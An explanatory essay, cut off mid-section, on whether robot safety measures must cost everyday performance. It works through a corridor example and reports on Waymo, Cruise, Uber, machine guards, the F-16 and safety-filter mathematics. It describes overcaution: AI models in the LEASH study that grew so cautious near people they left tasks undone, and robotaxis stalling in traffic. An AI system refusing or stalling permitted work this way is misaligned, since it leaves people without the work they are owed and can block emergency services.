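# Should safety make robots perform worse in ordinary conditions?

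## What is in dispute: a robot that is safe but slower

Safe planning is the part of robotics concerned with how robots can do their work without injuring people or damaging things. Accidents are rare, but the precautions against them often run all the time, so delivery robots, factory arms, drones and driverless cars may work more slowly even when nothing is wrong. People disagree about whether that slowness is a design fault, a necessary part of protection, or a drawback to weigh against the harm it prevents.

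The decisions that matter happen in the planner, the part of a robot's software that chooses its next actions to reach a goal. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) divides the work of a driverless car into sensing, planning and acting. The sensors build a picture of the surroundings, the planner decides what to do, and the motors and brakes carry out the decision. Most other robots work in much the same way.

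### The corridor and the door

For example, a delivery robot might carry parcels 20 m along a corridor, passing a doorway. Once in every 1,000 trips, a person steps out of the doorway just as the robot arrives. The robot can travel at 1.5 m/s (a brisk walk) or 0.5 m/s, and the example ignores the time it takes to change speed. The trip takes 13.3 s at the higher speed and 40 s at the lower speed. If the robot slows only for the 2 m before the door, it takes 12 s to cover 18 m and 4 s to cover the other 2 m, for a total of 16 s.

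The figure of 2 m comes from the robot's stopping distance. A robot moving at speed v, with a reaction time t and brakes that slow it at a rate a, needs a distance of vt + v²/2a to stop. If the reaction takes half a second and the brakes slow the robot by 1 m/s every second, it needs just under 2 m to stop from 1.5 m/s and less than 0.4 m from 0.5 m/s. The example assumes that from this close, the robot's sensor can see round the door frame.

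This case is simplified but plausible. *Watch out! There may be a Human* (2022) describes an indoor robot that detects doorways and narrow passages in its laser scans and allows for people who may be standing out of sight beyond them. *Speed Maps* (Cosgun, 2021) came even closer to the corridor case, with a wheeled robot in an office and a bystander just round a blind corner. The robot could travel at up to 1.5 m/s in open corridors, 0.5 m/s in intermediate zones, and 0.15 m/s in rooms and right at the corner. It reached its goal in 28 s, against 29.1 s with a single cap of 1.0 m/s, and gave the bystander more room. This was one demonstration, and the robot with zones had the higher top speed, so it doesn't show that a robot can be more cautious without performing worse.

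However, a single intermediate speed is a poor compromise. At 1.0 m/s throughout, the corridor robot would take 20 s, 4 s longer than if it slowed at the door, and it would still need a full metre to stop when the person appeared.

### Averages and guarantees

Ordinary conditions are the situations in which no accident is near, and they make up nearly all of a robot's working time. In the corridor, they are the 999 trips on which nobody comes through the door. Average-case performance is how well the robot does its task, averaged over the situations it meets. The measure could be time, success rate or energy; here it is the mean trip time.

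A rare event barely changes an average. If the robot stops for the person and waits 10 s, the mean trip time over 1,000 trips rises by 0.01 s. If it fails to stop and knocks the person down, the mean may not change at all. Protecting the person therefore requires a safety constraint, a condition such as "never run into anyone" that the robot must not violate, whatever it would gain by doing so.

In *The Safety Filter*, a review of methods for keeping robots out of accidents, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) distinguish probabilistic guarantees that a robot will obey its safety constraints from stronger, robust ones. A probabilistic guarantee lets the robot fail with some small stated probability, which they think is appropriate for a robot vacuum cleaner but much less so for a car. A robust guarantee, usually called a worst-case guarantee, holds in every situation allowed by stated assumptions, however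 unlikely. Unlike an average, which can hide rare failures, it ignores how well the robot usually performs. A robot that never moves would satisfy it, though Hsu and his co-authors note that some customers may return such a robot.

Much depends on the stated assumptions. In *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments*, Graubohm, Salem and colleagues (2023) solved the same stopping-distance equation for speed and applied it to a simulated car in a narrow street, where a pedestrian might walk out from behind any of three large parked camper vans.

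- With no allowance for hidden pedestrians, the car finished the route in 16.8 s.
- With pedestrians at walking pace, a one-second reaction time and ordinary braking, it took 29.1 s.
- With sprinting pedestrians, slow reactions and black ice, it took 76.0 s, and the speed limit beside the vans fell below a centimetre per second.

Even the 29.1 s version leaves some collisions possible, such as one with a running child. How much slower a safe car is therefore depends on what it must be safe against. In *Anca Dragan Interview* (Conn, 2017), the roboticist Anca Dragan pointed out that safety proofs depend on assumptions and that designers can easily forget important constraints. The corridor robot's safety guarantee, for instance, would not cover a second door that was missing from the map.

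### Two kinds of loss

The robot that crawls the whole way loses 26.7 s per trip against the fastest plan. Only some of that has anything to do with the person behind the door. Write T for the mean trip time. Then

T(actual) − T(best) = [T(best safe) − T(best)] + [T(actual) − T(best safe)]

40 − 13.3 = [16 − 13.3] + [40 − 16]

26.7 s = 2.7 s + 24 s

The 2.7 s is the unavoidable loss, the gap between the best plan and the best plan that is also safe, given the robot's sensors and brakes. The 24 s is the avoidable loss, the gap between the best safe plan and what the robot does. This avoidable loss is nine tenths of the delay and adds no protection, because it comes from driving slowly along stretches of corridor where nobody can appear.

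Experiments also show avoidable loss. *Dynamic Constraint Reconstruction Based Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2026) compares controllers for a four-jointed excavator arm, two of which never broke the safety limits. The arm strayed from its intended path by an average of 0.374 under the one with a fixed worst-case margin, and by 0.140 under the one that estimated disturbances as it worked. Both were equally safe in the test, so at least that difference was avoidable. In *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty* (2026), a worst-case controller stayed an average of 6.27 m from its safety limit, while one that learned about its surroundings stayed 0.53 m away.

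The main reason to build the robot that always moves slowly is that it is simple. A rule of "never exceed 0.5 m/s" is easy to check and requires neither a map of the doors nor a detector that might miss one. Andre Platzer, a computer scientist who builds tools for proving such systems correct, told Creighton (2018), in *How to Create AI That Can Safely Navigate Our World*, that the simplicity behind predictable safety is "somewhat at odds with" the flexibility that intelligent machines need. Even when a loss of performance is avoidable in principle, avoiding it can take years of engineering.

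The unavoidable part of the delay also depends on the hardware. Each metre at the lower speed adds 1.33 s to the corridor robot's trip. Brakes twice as strong would shorten the slow stretch to about 1.3 m and the delay to 1.75 s. A camera covering the far side of the door would remove nearly all of the delay, since the robot could keep its speed whenever nobody was there.

Mandaokar and Rinner (2026), in *RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs*, give a similar calculation for a drone that dodges sideways instead of braking. Its top safe speed is 3.44 m/s if it detects a stationary obstacle 2 m away, and 6.89 m/s if it detects the obstacle at 4 m. With two and a half times the sideways acceleration, the limit at 2 m rises to 5.37 m/s. Quicker electronics help little at these ranges, since cutting the sensing delay from 26 to 7 milliseconds raises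 the limit only from 3.38 to 3.49 m/s.

Conservatism, the tendency of a safety measure to block actions that would have been safe, is easy to confuse with avoidable loss. The crawling robot is conservative all along the corridor. The robot that slows only at the door is also conservative on 999 trips out of 1,000, because nobody is there and full speed would do no harm. But it can't know that beforehand, so this conservatism is part of the unavoidable loss, and only a better view through the door can remove it.

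### What each dangerous event costs

Because the danger is rare, small delays add up to a good deal before the precaution is needed once.

| Plan | Trip time | Delay per trip | Delay per dangerous event | Stops for the person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s throughout | 13.3 s | none | none | no |
| 0.5 m/s for the 2 m before the door | 16 s | 2.7 s | about 44 minutes | yes |
| 0.5 m/s throughout | 40 s | 26.7 s | about 7.4 hours | yes |

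The last two robots protect the same person equally well, so it is hard to see what could justify 7.4 hours of delay per event if 44 minutes will do. Whether even the 44 minutes are worth it is open to dispute. The delay is 2.7 s per trip, which few people waiting for a parcel would notice. But if the person stepped out once in a million trips instead of once in a thousand, the same precaution would add about 31 days of delay per event.

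### Three views and what divides them

*Ordinary performance must not suffer.* A good planner can guard against rare accidents and still do everyday work well, so safety does not excuse doing that work badly. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors lean this way. They ask for safety rules that produce agile driving because they expect "overly-defensive driving" to confuse other drivers and block traffic.

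*Safety comes first.* On this view, a robot must satisfy the safety constraint however much that slows it down. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) put the protection of individuals above "all other utilitarian considerations" and wanted cars that drive defensively.

*Delay should be weighed against harm.* On this view, both are measured on one scale, and the robot slows down only where the expected harm it avoids outweighs the lost time. Even the 2.7 s at the door is justified only if it prevents enough harm. A planner of this kind may work with a risk allowance, which is a total probability of failure that it can use up over the course of a plan.

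All three can agree to remove the 24 s, provided the robot can find the door. They disagree about the 2.7 s and about what to do when the robot might miss the door. Most of the disagreement depends on three questions.

If safety measures barely reduce a robot's performance, there is little left to dispute. Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Recoverability, Not Invariance* that the usual formal methods directly reduce performance because they steer a robot away from the limits where it works best. They propose leaving its normal behaviour alone until a certified switch to a recovery mode. In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let general-purpose AI models control robot arms and found that extra safety checks added very little time. However, some of the models became so cautious around people on a real robot that they left tasks undone, a loss that measuring the added time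 does not capture.

Both the saving of 24 s and safety filters depend on the robot's ability to recognise danger. A safety filter is a module that steps in only when a proposed action could lead to an accident. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) studies filters that work from a learned summary of the robot's sensor data. If a safe scene and a dangerous one produce the same summary, the filter has to treat them alike, so it can refuse the dangerous action only by refusing the safe one as well. A designer who doubts that the robot can recognise danger can plan for the worst case instead. *OA-MPC* (2022) has the robot allow for every movement that anyone hidden from its sensors might make, and always keep a plan to stop.

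The customer and the delivery company gain the 2.7 s, but the risk falls on the person behind the door, who may never have ordered a parcel. The German commission wrote that those who generate mobility risks "must not sacrifice non-involved parties". It was writing about unavoidable accidents, so applying the rule to a robot's everyday speed needs a further argument. Graubohm and his co-authors reach a related conclusion from the engineering side. They argue that developers should not decide by themselves which collisions a vehicle may leave possible, and that the choice needs a public debate.

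## The case that safety does not excuse poor ordinary performance

The delivery robot that moves slowly along the whole corridor loses 24 s a trip without protecting anyone, and hardly anyone would defend that. People who believe ordinary performance must not suffer go further and treat slow or clumsy everyday work as a defect. They think a designer who blames safety for a delay should have to show that no safe plan could have avoided it.

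One argument that safety does not excuse poor ordinary performance is that poor performance gets people hurt. A robot that stops whenever it is unsure may stop in front of an ambulance. Workers disable guards that slow them down, and a customer who finds the safe machine too slow can buy an unsafe one. A weaker argument is that poor performance wastes people's time, since one can reply that a life is worth more than a few seconds.

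### Cars that stop in the road

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that over 1,500 of Waymo's driverless taxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times. Between them, at least three cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

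Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 of them on the day of the blackout. But the cars sometimes requested confirmation from a remote worker before crossing. With so many lights out at once, the requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and some cars waited in the road. Waymo had introduced these checks early on "out of an abundance of caution". After the blackout, it began sending its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross "more decisively".

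A remote worker's check delays a car by a few seconds when requests are spread out, but it can stop a fleet when one event makes all the cars send requests at once. Suppose 20 remote workers each answer two requests a minute, or 40 in total. If 10 requests arrive each minute, cars hardly wait. If 60 arrive each minute, the queue grows by 20 a minute, and after half an hour it holds 600 cars. The last of them will wait another 15 minutes. These numbers are invented, since Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote workers it has for each car.

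Some of the stopped robotaxis then blocked others, according to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre. Clearing a jam like that may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if the company treats each car as if it were alone on the road.

The delay may have been avoidable. Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of driverless cars, thought the failure "entirely foreseeable", Smart Cities Dive reported. Waymo's own remedy supports him. The cars could already cross a dark junction, but they lacked information about the power cut, or enough people to answer their requests for help. But a citywide blackout is hardly ordinary conditions. A company could reasonably say that its precaution caused almost no trouble until the blackout, which makes this a complaint about emergency planning more than about everyday performance.

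That defence is harder to make for an incident in Austin, Texas, where the power was on. Early on 1 March 2026, a gunman killed three people and injured 15 in the city's nightlife district. A Waymo car picking up a passenger nearby tried to make a U-turn and stopped sideways across the road, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). An ambulance behind it had to find another route. Waymo's remote workers respond to a car's requests for guidance but do not drive it. A police officer got in and moved the car within two minutes of arriving, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported, and the local ambulance service said the delay had no significant effect on patient care.

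Although mass shootings are rare, ambulances and fire engines are common, as the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), pointed out in a letter to the developers of driverless cars. NHTSA described a "clear pattern" of their vehicles interfering with emergency workers and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are "edge cases", the industry's term for situations too unusual to plan for in detail. It called an inability to handle these scenes a functional insufficiency, meaning a fault in what the car can do even when every part works as intended.

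However, the letter covers two different kinds of failure. Some cars blocked ambulances and firefighters. Others drove straight into emergency scenes or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones, and those cars needed more caution. Local figures also mix different kinds of failure. Axios' *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo* (2026) counts 172 incidents involving Waymo cars reported to the city since July 2024, about a third of which the city classed as safety issues. The city's wider list for all driverless cars includes blocked traffic, near misses and cars that ignored police officers. Austin's school district also issued Waymo 25 tickets in about seven months for illegally passing school buses. These totals therefore can't show how much harm over-caution causes.

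Federal investigators found that a Waymo car passed a school bus in January 2026 because a remote worker had wrongly told it that it could. Asking a person before moving, which seems cautious, protects people only to the extent that the person answers correctly.

The usual reply is that a stop does less harm than a collision, which is surely true of most stops. In Austin, the car caused alarm and a detour, but the patients seem to have been no worse off. That stop was brief, however, because the police had a way to move the car. A campaigner for safer transport told the Tribune that no such system had existed four years earlier. In San Francisco, Waymo once took almost an hour to respond to the city.

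The reply also benefits from how harm is recorded. When a robot hits somebody, a crash report identifies the robot, but when a stopped robot delays an ambulance, the person harmed may be several streets away, and the harm may appear only in a hospital's records, if at all. Comparing stopping with colliding therefore tends to make stopping look safer than it is, though there is no good estimate of the size of this bias.

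### Braking for nothing

Hard braking for a danger that isn't there can cause a collision directly. The stopping distances that govern the corridor robot also govern whoever is following it. Suppose a driverless car and a cyclist behind it are both moving at speed v. The car brakes at rate a, and the cyclist reacts after a time t and brakes at a lower rate b. To avoid hitting the car, the cyclist needs a gap of at least

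vt + v²/2b − v²/2a

If a car and the bicycle behind it are both travelling at 8 m/s (29 km/h), the cyclist takes one second to react, and the car slows by 8 m/s every second and the bicycle by 4, the cyclist needs a gap of 8 + 8 − 4 = 12 m to avoid a collision. Many cyclists in a city ride closer than that, so hard braking puts them at risk. That risk comes with avoiding something worse when the car brakes for a real pedestrian, but it benefits nobody when the car brakes for a shadow.

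In December 2022, NHTSA began investigating Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, over hard braking by its cars. According to Cruise, the agency had received three reports of rear-end collisions in which the cars braked hard in response to someone approaching quickly from behind. This is an odd response, since braking makes a rear-end collision more likely. All three cars had a safety driver on board.

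NHTSA's investigation covered 7,632 reports of hard braking. The agency concluded that Cruise's cars had contributed to 10 crashes, four of which injured a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian or cyclist. In August 2024 Cruise recalled the software, citing wrong predictions about road users following closely and mistaken reactions to supposed dangers ahead. According to NHTSA's recall notice, "Unexpected braking can increase the risk of a crash."

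Ten crashes in 7,632 events is about one in 760. This low rate is limited evidence for caution, because NHTSA selected the events by how sharply the car slowed, whether or not it should have. The total therefore doesn't show how many collisions the braking prevented or how many of the events were false alarms. The Independent (2024) reported that the agency found no crashes from cars stopping inappropriately. Together, the findings suggest that a car that stops and stays put is less dangerous to those around it than one that brakes suddenly in moving traffic.

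This matters for the design of safe robots because many of them use braking as their backup action when they reject the planner's choice. Braking is a good backup action in an empty corridor, but it may not be when someone is pushing a heavy trolley close behind, and a robot that looks only forwards cannot distinguish the two cases.

### The pull-over that dragged a pedestrian

Cruise was also responsible for the best-known case of a safety manoeuvre making things worse. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a street in San Francisco against the signal when a car with a human driver hit her and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her at about 30 km/h and stopped. Less than a tenth of a second later, it moved off again to pull over and dragged her underneath it for about 6 m at up to 12 km/h.

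According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), such manoeuvres are meant to "minimize safety risks and other disruption" after a collision. In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others stay where it was, depending on what it had hit, where and how hard. The engineering consultancy Exponent reconstructed what went wrong, and Cruise (2024) filed the analysis with a Californian regulator.

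Just before the impact, the car's laser sensors detected only the woman's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side impact triggered a pull-over into the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, so even this mistake should have done no harm. But its map misplaced the edge of the lane, and the car drove on to look for a better place to stop.

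The car stopped when the woman's body held back one of the wheels and the software detected that the wheels were turning by different amounts. Koopman (2024) notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that it might otherwise have continued for up to 30 m. A remote worker connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already moving. Exponent judged that an alert human driver would have known that some sort of impact had occurred and would not have driven on without looking.

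When something goes wrong, a driverless car tries to reach a stable stop, which engineers call a "minimal risk condition". Koopman notes that the definition does not require the risk to be minimal. Pulling over is safer than stopping in a lane only if the car correctly detects what is around and beneath it.

The crash therefore shows that a fallback can be dangerous, but it is poor evidence that robots should be less cautious, because the woman needed the car to stay still. Cruise's remedy was new software that would have kept the car where it was, and Koopman recommends a short wait for remote help after a collision, even if the public dislikes the disruption.

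The motive for the manoeuvre is also awkward for this argument. Clearing the lane after a minor bump is good ordinary performance because it keeps traffic moving. Cruise estimated that a collision that risked serious injury in this way would recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles, so pulling over was presumably sensible nearly every time. Koopman says one can imagine that criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking streets encouraged the design, though he gives no evidence that it did. If it did, the demand that safe robots stay out of people's way contributed to the injury.

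A similar difficulty arose a few seconds earlier. While the woman was walking across the robotaxi's lane, the car sped up from about 9 to 22 km/h because it predicted that she would be gone when it arrived. The prediction was correct, and an efficient driver might have done the same, but the car was going faster as a result when the other vehicle threw her back into its lane. Koopman, using Exponent's figures, says that the car could have avoided her by braking as soon as she landed, but Exponent's summary says that the collision may not have been avoidable.

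Stopping, braking and pulling over are each right in some circumstances and harmful in others, so the argument from harm does not show that caution is dangerous in general. A robot that cannot tell which circumstances it is in will sometimes choose badly. Better knowledge of its surroundings would improve both its safety and its everyday work. The robots lacked that knowledge in the blackout, the Austin U-turn and the Cruise incident, and making them bolder or more timid would not have fully made up for it.

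### Guards that workers switch off

Often people, rather than the robot, decide whether it operates cautiously. Many factory machines have a guard door with a switch that cuts the power when the door opens. A fitter setting up a job may need to watch the tool while it moves, which the closed door prevents. So he fixes a spare key or magnet into the switch, and the machine runs with the door open. If he leaves it there, whoever does the routine work afterwards also loses the guard's protection.

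The HVBG, the main association of German industrial accident insurers, studied this in *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* ("Tampering with Protective Devices on Machines", 2006). It estimated that people bypass about 37% of the protective devices on metalworking machines, either permanently or temporarily. The estimate came from a survey, and people may not report their own tampering accurately. But even half that rate would be far too high to blame on a few reckless workers.

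A comparison of safeguards should therefore account for the time each one is out of action. If accidents are equally likely at all times, a guard that would prevent every accident but is out of action 37% of the time prevents 63% of them. A guard that prevents 80% and that nobody bothers to bypass does better. The gap may be wider in practice, because people tend to bypass a guard during setup and fault-finding, when their hands are nearest the tool.

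The same could happen in the corridor. If staff get tired of waiting 40 s for parcels and switch off the crawling robot's speed limit on one trip in five, then in a million trips it will meet 200 people at the door at full speed. The robot that slows only for the last 2 m gives staff much less reason to interfere, because it delays them by 2.7 s.

Developers can do the same thing in software. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to the preliminary report of the US National Transportation Safety Board, the car's system detected the need to brake hard 1.3 s before the impact. But Uber had disabled computer-controlled emergency braking to reduce the potential for erratic behaviour, and relied on the human operator to step in. The safeguard produced too many false alarms, so it was switched off when it was needed.

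None of this proves that the people who switched off the guards were right to. Their impatience is evidence that the guards were annoying, but an annoying guard may still be justified. A worker who opens a guard a thousand times without injury may conclude that it is useless, but he has learned only that the accident is rarer than one in a few hundred. Employers who pay by output add to the pressure to bypass guards. Many drivers exceed speed limits, and few people think this shows that the limits are too low.

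That reply is correct about who is to blame, but a designer has to predict what will happen to people in a real factory. If a third of them will defeat the guard, its performance on paper is irrelevant. The designer can make the switch harder to fool, and managers can supervise more closely. But under ISO 14119, the international standard for guard switches, designers should first look at why someone would want to defeat the device and reduce that incentive where they can. This seems the right order, because a guard that lets the fitter watch the tool at a safe low speed removes his reason to defeat it, while a better switch mostly makes defeating it harder.

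### A safeguard that pilots leave on

Fighter pilots have strong reasons to reject a safety device that interferes with their flying, so the F-16 is an instructive case. Pilots sometimes fly working F-16s into the ground because they lose track of their height or pass out in a hard turn. Earlier systems sounded a warning, which could not help an unconscious pilot, and conscious pilots learned to ignore warnings that went off during deliberate low flying.

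The US Air Force began fielding the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System in 2014. The system compares the jet's position with a stored map of the terrain and repeatedly calculates the path the jet would take if it rolled upright and then pulled up hard. As long as that escape path clears the ground, the system does nothing, however low or steeply the pilot flies. When the path is about to touch a thin safety margin above the terrain, the system takes over, flies the manoeuvre and hands back control.

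Its designers worked to three requirements in a fixed order:

1. *Do no harm.* The system must not itself endanger the pilot or the aircraft.
2. *Do not impede.* It must not interfere with what the pilot is trying to do.
3. *Avoid collisions.*

The device's purpose comes last because of the same problem that affects machine guards. If the system pulled up during an attack run, pilots would switch it off, and then it would prevent no collisions. By putting "do not impede" second, the designers accept some crashes that an earlier, more intrusive manoeuvre would have prevented, so that the system is on when a pilot passes out.

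In 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn over Arizona and his F-16 dived towards the ground. The jet's automatic ground collision avoidance system pulled it out of the dive, and he recovered and flew home. By the early 2020s the Air Force credited the system with saving about ten aircraft and slightly more people, since some F-16s carry two. These counts depend on judging what would have happened without the system, but there is little doubt when a pilot is unconscious in a steep dive.

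The F-16 provides the best example of a safeguard with almost no effect on ordinary use, but it is also an unusually easy case. Mountains don't move and the Air Force has maps of them, so the system can wait until the last moment to act without losing anything. The corridor robot can't wait, because it must slow down before it can detect whether anyone is in the doorway. Its unavoidable loss is 2.7 s a trip, while the jet's is close to zero, and designers can't close that gap however closely they follow "do not impede".

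The jet's record supports the claim that poor ordinary performance is a sign of bad design when a robot knows its surroundings well and has a reliable last-moment escape. It is weaker evidence for robots on a crowded pavement, where the hazards move.

### When safety costs the buyer

The last argument concerns robots that nobody buys. Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on making AI systems do what people intend, discussed a similar problem in a 2019 talk, *Current Work in AI Alignment*. He used "alignment tax" to mean whatever money, time or performance developers give up by insisting on an AI system that is trying to do what its users want. If the tax is high, some developers will refuse to accept it, and competition will favour them. Christiano saw two ways to respond, either making people more willing to accept the tax or reducing it.

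In the corridor, the unsafe robot can make about 270 trips an hour, the robot that slows at the door 225, and the one that crawls 90. To match the output of ten unsafe robots, a company must buy 12 of the first safe kind or 30 of the second, a tax of 20% or 200%. Many companies might accept a 20% tax, but a 200% tax gives them a reason to buy the unsafe robot instead. Each company that does so puts an unsafe robot in a corridor, so the crawling robot's poor performance leads to injuries even though it never touches anyone itself.

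How much performance a system loses when developers make it safer can depend heavily on the method they use. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) took language models that solve problems by writing out their reasoning and trained them to refuse harmful requests. The models became safer but worse at reasoning problems. Training on curt refusals made them safest, but it reduced their accuracy several times as much as training on examples in which the model reasoned about the request before answering. The study tested language models, not robots, and a wrong answer to a test question is a different kind of loss from a robot delivering a parcel late.

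If the performance lost to safety depends so much on the method, developers who report a large loss may have used a poor method. This is good support for the view that safety does not excuse poor performance, but weaker support for the idea that the loss can always be eliminated. In the language-model experiment, the training that reduced performance less also produced less safe models, so part of the improvement in performance came from accepting less safety.

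Another reply is that if unsafe robots outsell safe ones, a government can ban the unsafe ones, just as governments ban cars without brakes even though they would be cheaper. Every company then faces the same performance penalty, and none gains by avoiding it. On this reply, competition is a reason for regulation and doesn't determine how cautious a robot should be.

Cruise's history partly supports the reply. After the crash of October 2023, California suspended the company's permits, its chief executive resigned and it cut 24% of its remaining workforce. An unsafe robot can be very expensive if a regulator is paying attention. But Koopman thinks Cruise had to stop operating arguably more because it failed to tell officials about the dragging than because of the crash itself, so the penalty for the unsafe design alone might have been smaller. Regulation can also be slow. Texas barred its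 cities from regulating driverless cars in 2017, and the state's own requirement that operators obtain authorisation was not due to take effect until the end of May 2026, almost three months after the shooting in Austin. During a gap that long, buyers and developers decide for themselves how much safety to pay for, and a safe robot is much easier to choose if it also works well.

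## How a safety filter leaves safe actions alone

The F-16's ground-collision system is a safety filter for a pilot's actions, and the same idea works when the actions come from a robot's planner. Such filters are the main technical reason to expect that a robot can be made safe with little loss of performance in ordinary conditions. A low speed limit slows the robot all day, whereas an ideal filter has no effect until the planner outputs a dangerous action.

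### Failure states and safe states

A robot's state is a list of numbers that is enough to predict what it and its surroundings will do next. For a robot driving straight at a wall, those numbers are its distance from the wall, d, and its speed, v. Designers start by specifying the failure states, which the robot must never enter. Here they are the states with d below zero, in which the robot's front would be past the surface of the wall.

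If a filter only checked whether the robot had already failed, it would step in too late. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a drone that has not hit anything yet but is flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it. A filter therefore works with a safe set, which contains no failure states. From every state in the set, the robot has some available action that keeps it in the set.

Finding a useful safe set is much harder than finding a safe one. In a building where nothing else moves, the states in which the robot is standing still and touching nothing form a safe set, but a filter based on it would never let the robot move. Hsu and his co-authors recall early driverless cars that could not find a safe enough gap to merge onto a moderately busy highway and took the off-ramp instead. Designers want the maximal safe set, which contains every state from which the robot can still avoid an accident.

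The filter repeats four steps, usually many times a second:

1. The planner proposes an action.
2. The filter predicts the state that this action would lead to.
3. If that state is in the safe set, the robot carries out the action unchanged.
4. If it is not, the robot carries out a backup action that keeps it in the safe set.

If the robot starts in the safe set, the filter keeps it there, so it never reaches a failure state, however bad its planner is. Engineers call a filter "perfect" or "least restrictive" if it uses the maximal safe set, because it then blocks an action only if the robot could no longer be guaranteed to avoid an accident after taking it.

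### The last half-metre before a wall

Suppose a robot is moving at 1.5 m/s towards a wall 20 m away. It reacts instantly and can brake at 2 m/s², but its planner is so poor that it always proposes carrying on at the same speed. The robot needs v²/2a to stop, which is 1.5²/(2 × 2) = 0.56 m, so the maximal safe set consists of the states with

d ≥ v²/4

For the first 19.44 m, which takes 12.96 s, carrying on keeps the robot in this set and the filter does nothing. Any further delay in braking would then make a crash unavoidable, so the filter brakes. The robot comes to rest at the wall 0.75 s later, for a total trip time of 13.7 s.

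Without the filter, the robot would hit the wall after 13.3 s. With the filter, it reaches the wall about 0.4 s later. This delay is unavoidable loss, since no safe plan reaches the wall sooner. The avoidable loss is zero, even though the planner has no information about walls.

### Computing the safe set

In the wall example, the stopping-distance formula gives the safe set directly. Most robots have no such formula, so designers have to compute the set. The most thorough method is Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which treats safety as a pursuit game between the robot and the worst disturbances it could face.

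The designer chooses a margin g(x) that is negative in the failure states x and positive elsewhere. For the wall, g is just the distance d. The value function V(x) is the smallest margin the robot will ever have, starting from x, if it acts as well as possible and everything else goes as badly as the assumptions allow. It satisfies

V(x) = min { g(x), max over u [ min over w V(f(x, u, w)) ] }

where u is the robot's action, w is a disturbance such as a gust of wind, and f gives the next state. A computer sets V equal to g at every point on a grid of states, then applies the equation repeatedly, working backwards in time, until the values stop changing. The maximal safe set is the region where V is zero or more. The filter then follows a switching rule:

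- If V(f(x, u, w)) ≥ 0 for every allowed disturbance w, apply the planner's action u.
- Otherwise, apply the action that makes the worst-case value of V as large as possible.

For the wall, V = d − v²/4, the gap that would remain if the robot braked fully from now on.

The result depends on which disturbances the designer allows for. Suppose the brakes might manage only 1.5 m/s². Then V = d − v²/3, and the filter starts braking 0.75 m from the wall. If the brakes are actually at full strength, braking briefly puts the robot back inside the safe set, so the filter lets the planner's action through and then has to brake again. Hsu and his co-authors call this rapid switching "chatter". The robot slows at 1.5 m/s² on average and the trip takes 13.8 s, so allowing for weak brakes adds an eighth of a second and makes the stop jerky.

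The size of the grid is a far bigger problem. With 100 values for each variable, the wall example needs 10,000 grid points and a robot with six variables needs a trillion. Hsu and his co-authors say this method can handle no more than about six variables. A humanoid robot with 29 joints has at least 58, an angle and a speed for each joint.

### Smaller corrections, made sooner

Control barrier functions avoid both the grid and the chatter. The designer supplies a function h(x) that is positive inside a safe set and zero at its edge, and the filter requires that

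dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(h) = kh, for some positive number k. Far from the edge, h may fall quickly. Close to the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all, so the robot cannot cross.

Among the actions that meet this condition, the filter picks the one closest to the planner's. If the robot's motion has the form dx/dt = F(x) + G(x)u, which covers many robots, it solves

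minimise ‖u − u(planner)‖² subject to ∇h(x)·(F(x) + G(x)u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

Finding the smallest correction is a quadratic program, a standard type of problem that computers solve quickly. If the planner's action already meets the condition, the smallest correction is zero, so the filter leaves the action unchanged.

For the wall, one can use h = d − v²/4 and let u be the robot's acceleration. Then dh/dt = −v(1 + u/2), and the condition becomes

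u ≤ 2(kh/v − 1)

The planner proposes u = 0, so the filter does nothing as long as kh is at least v. With k = 10 per second, the filter starts to act when h falls to 0.15 m, which is 0.71 m from the wall. It brakes gently at first and then harder. With k = 1 per second, it starts 2.06 m from the wall, and the robot moves slowly over the last stretch. Under this kind of filter the robot never touches the wall, so the table gives the time to come within a centimetre of it.

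| Filter | Distance at which it first acts | Time to within 1 cm of the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Switching rule | 0.56 m | 13.6 s |
| Switching rule, assuming weak brakes | 0.75 m | 13.7 s |
| Barrier function, k = 10 | 0.71 m | 13.6 s |
| Barrier function, k = 1 | 2.06 m | 17.0 s |

None of these robots hits the wall. The last one loses 3.4 s unnecessarily because one number was badly chosen.

There can be good reasons for a filter to intervene a little earlier than necessary, because intervening as rarely as possible doesn't always minimize interference. Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, compared filters that assist people in motor racing. Their smoother filter preserved the drivers' sense of control significantly better than a least-restrictive one did.

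Finding h is the harder problem. The value function V can serve as h where it is smooth enough, but then the designer still has to compute V. Hsu and his co-authors consider finding a valid h for complicated robots an open research problem.

### Checking one way out

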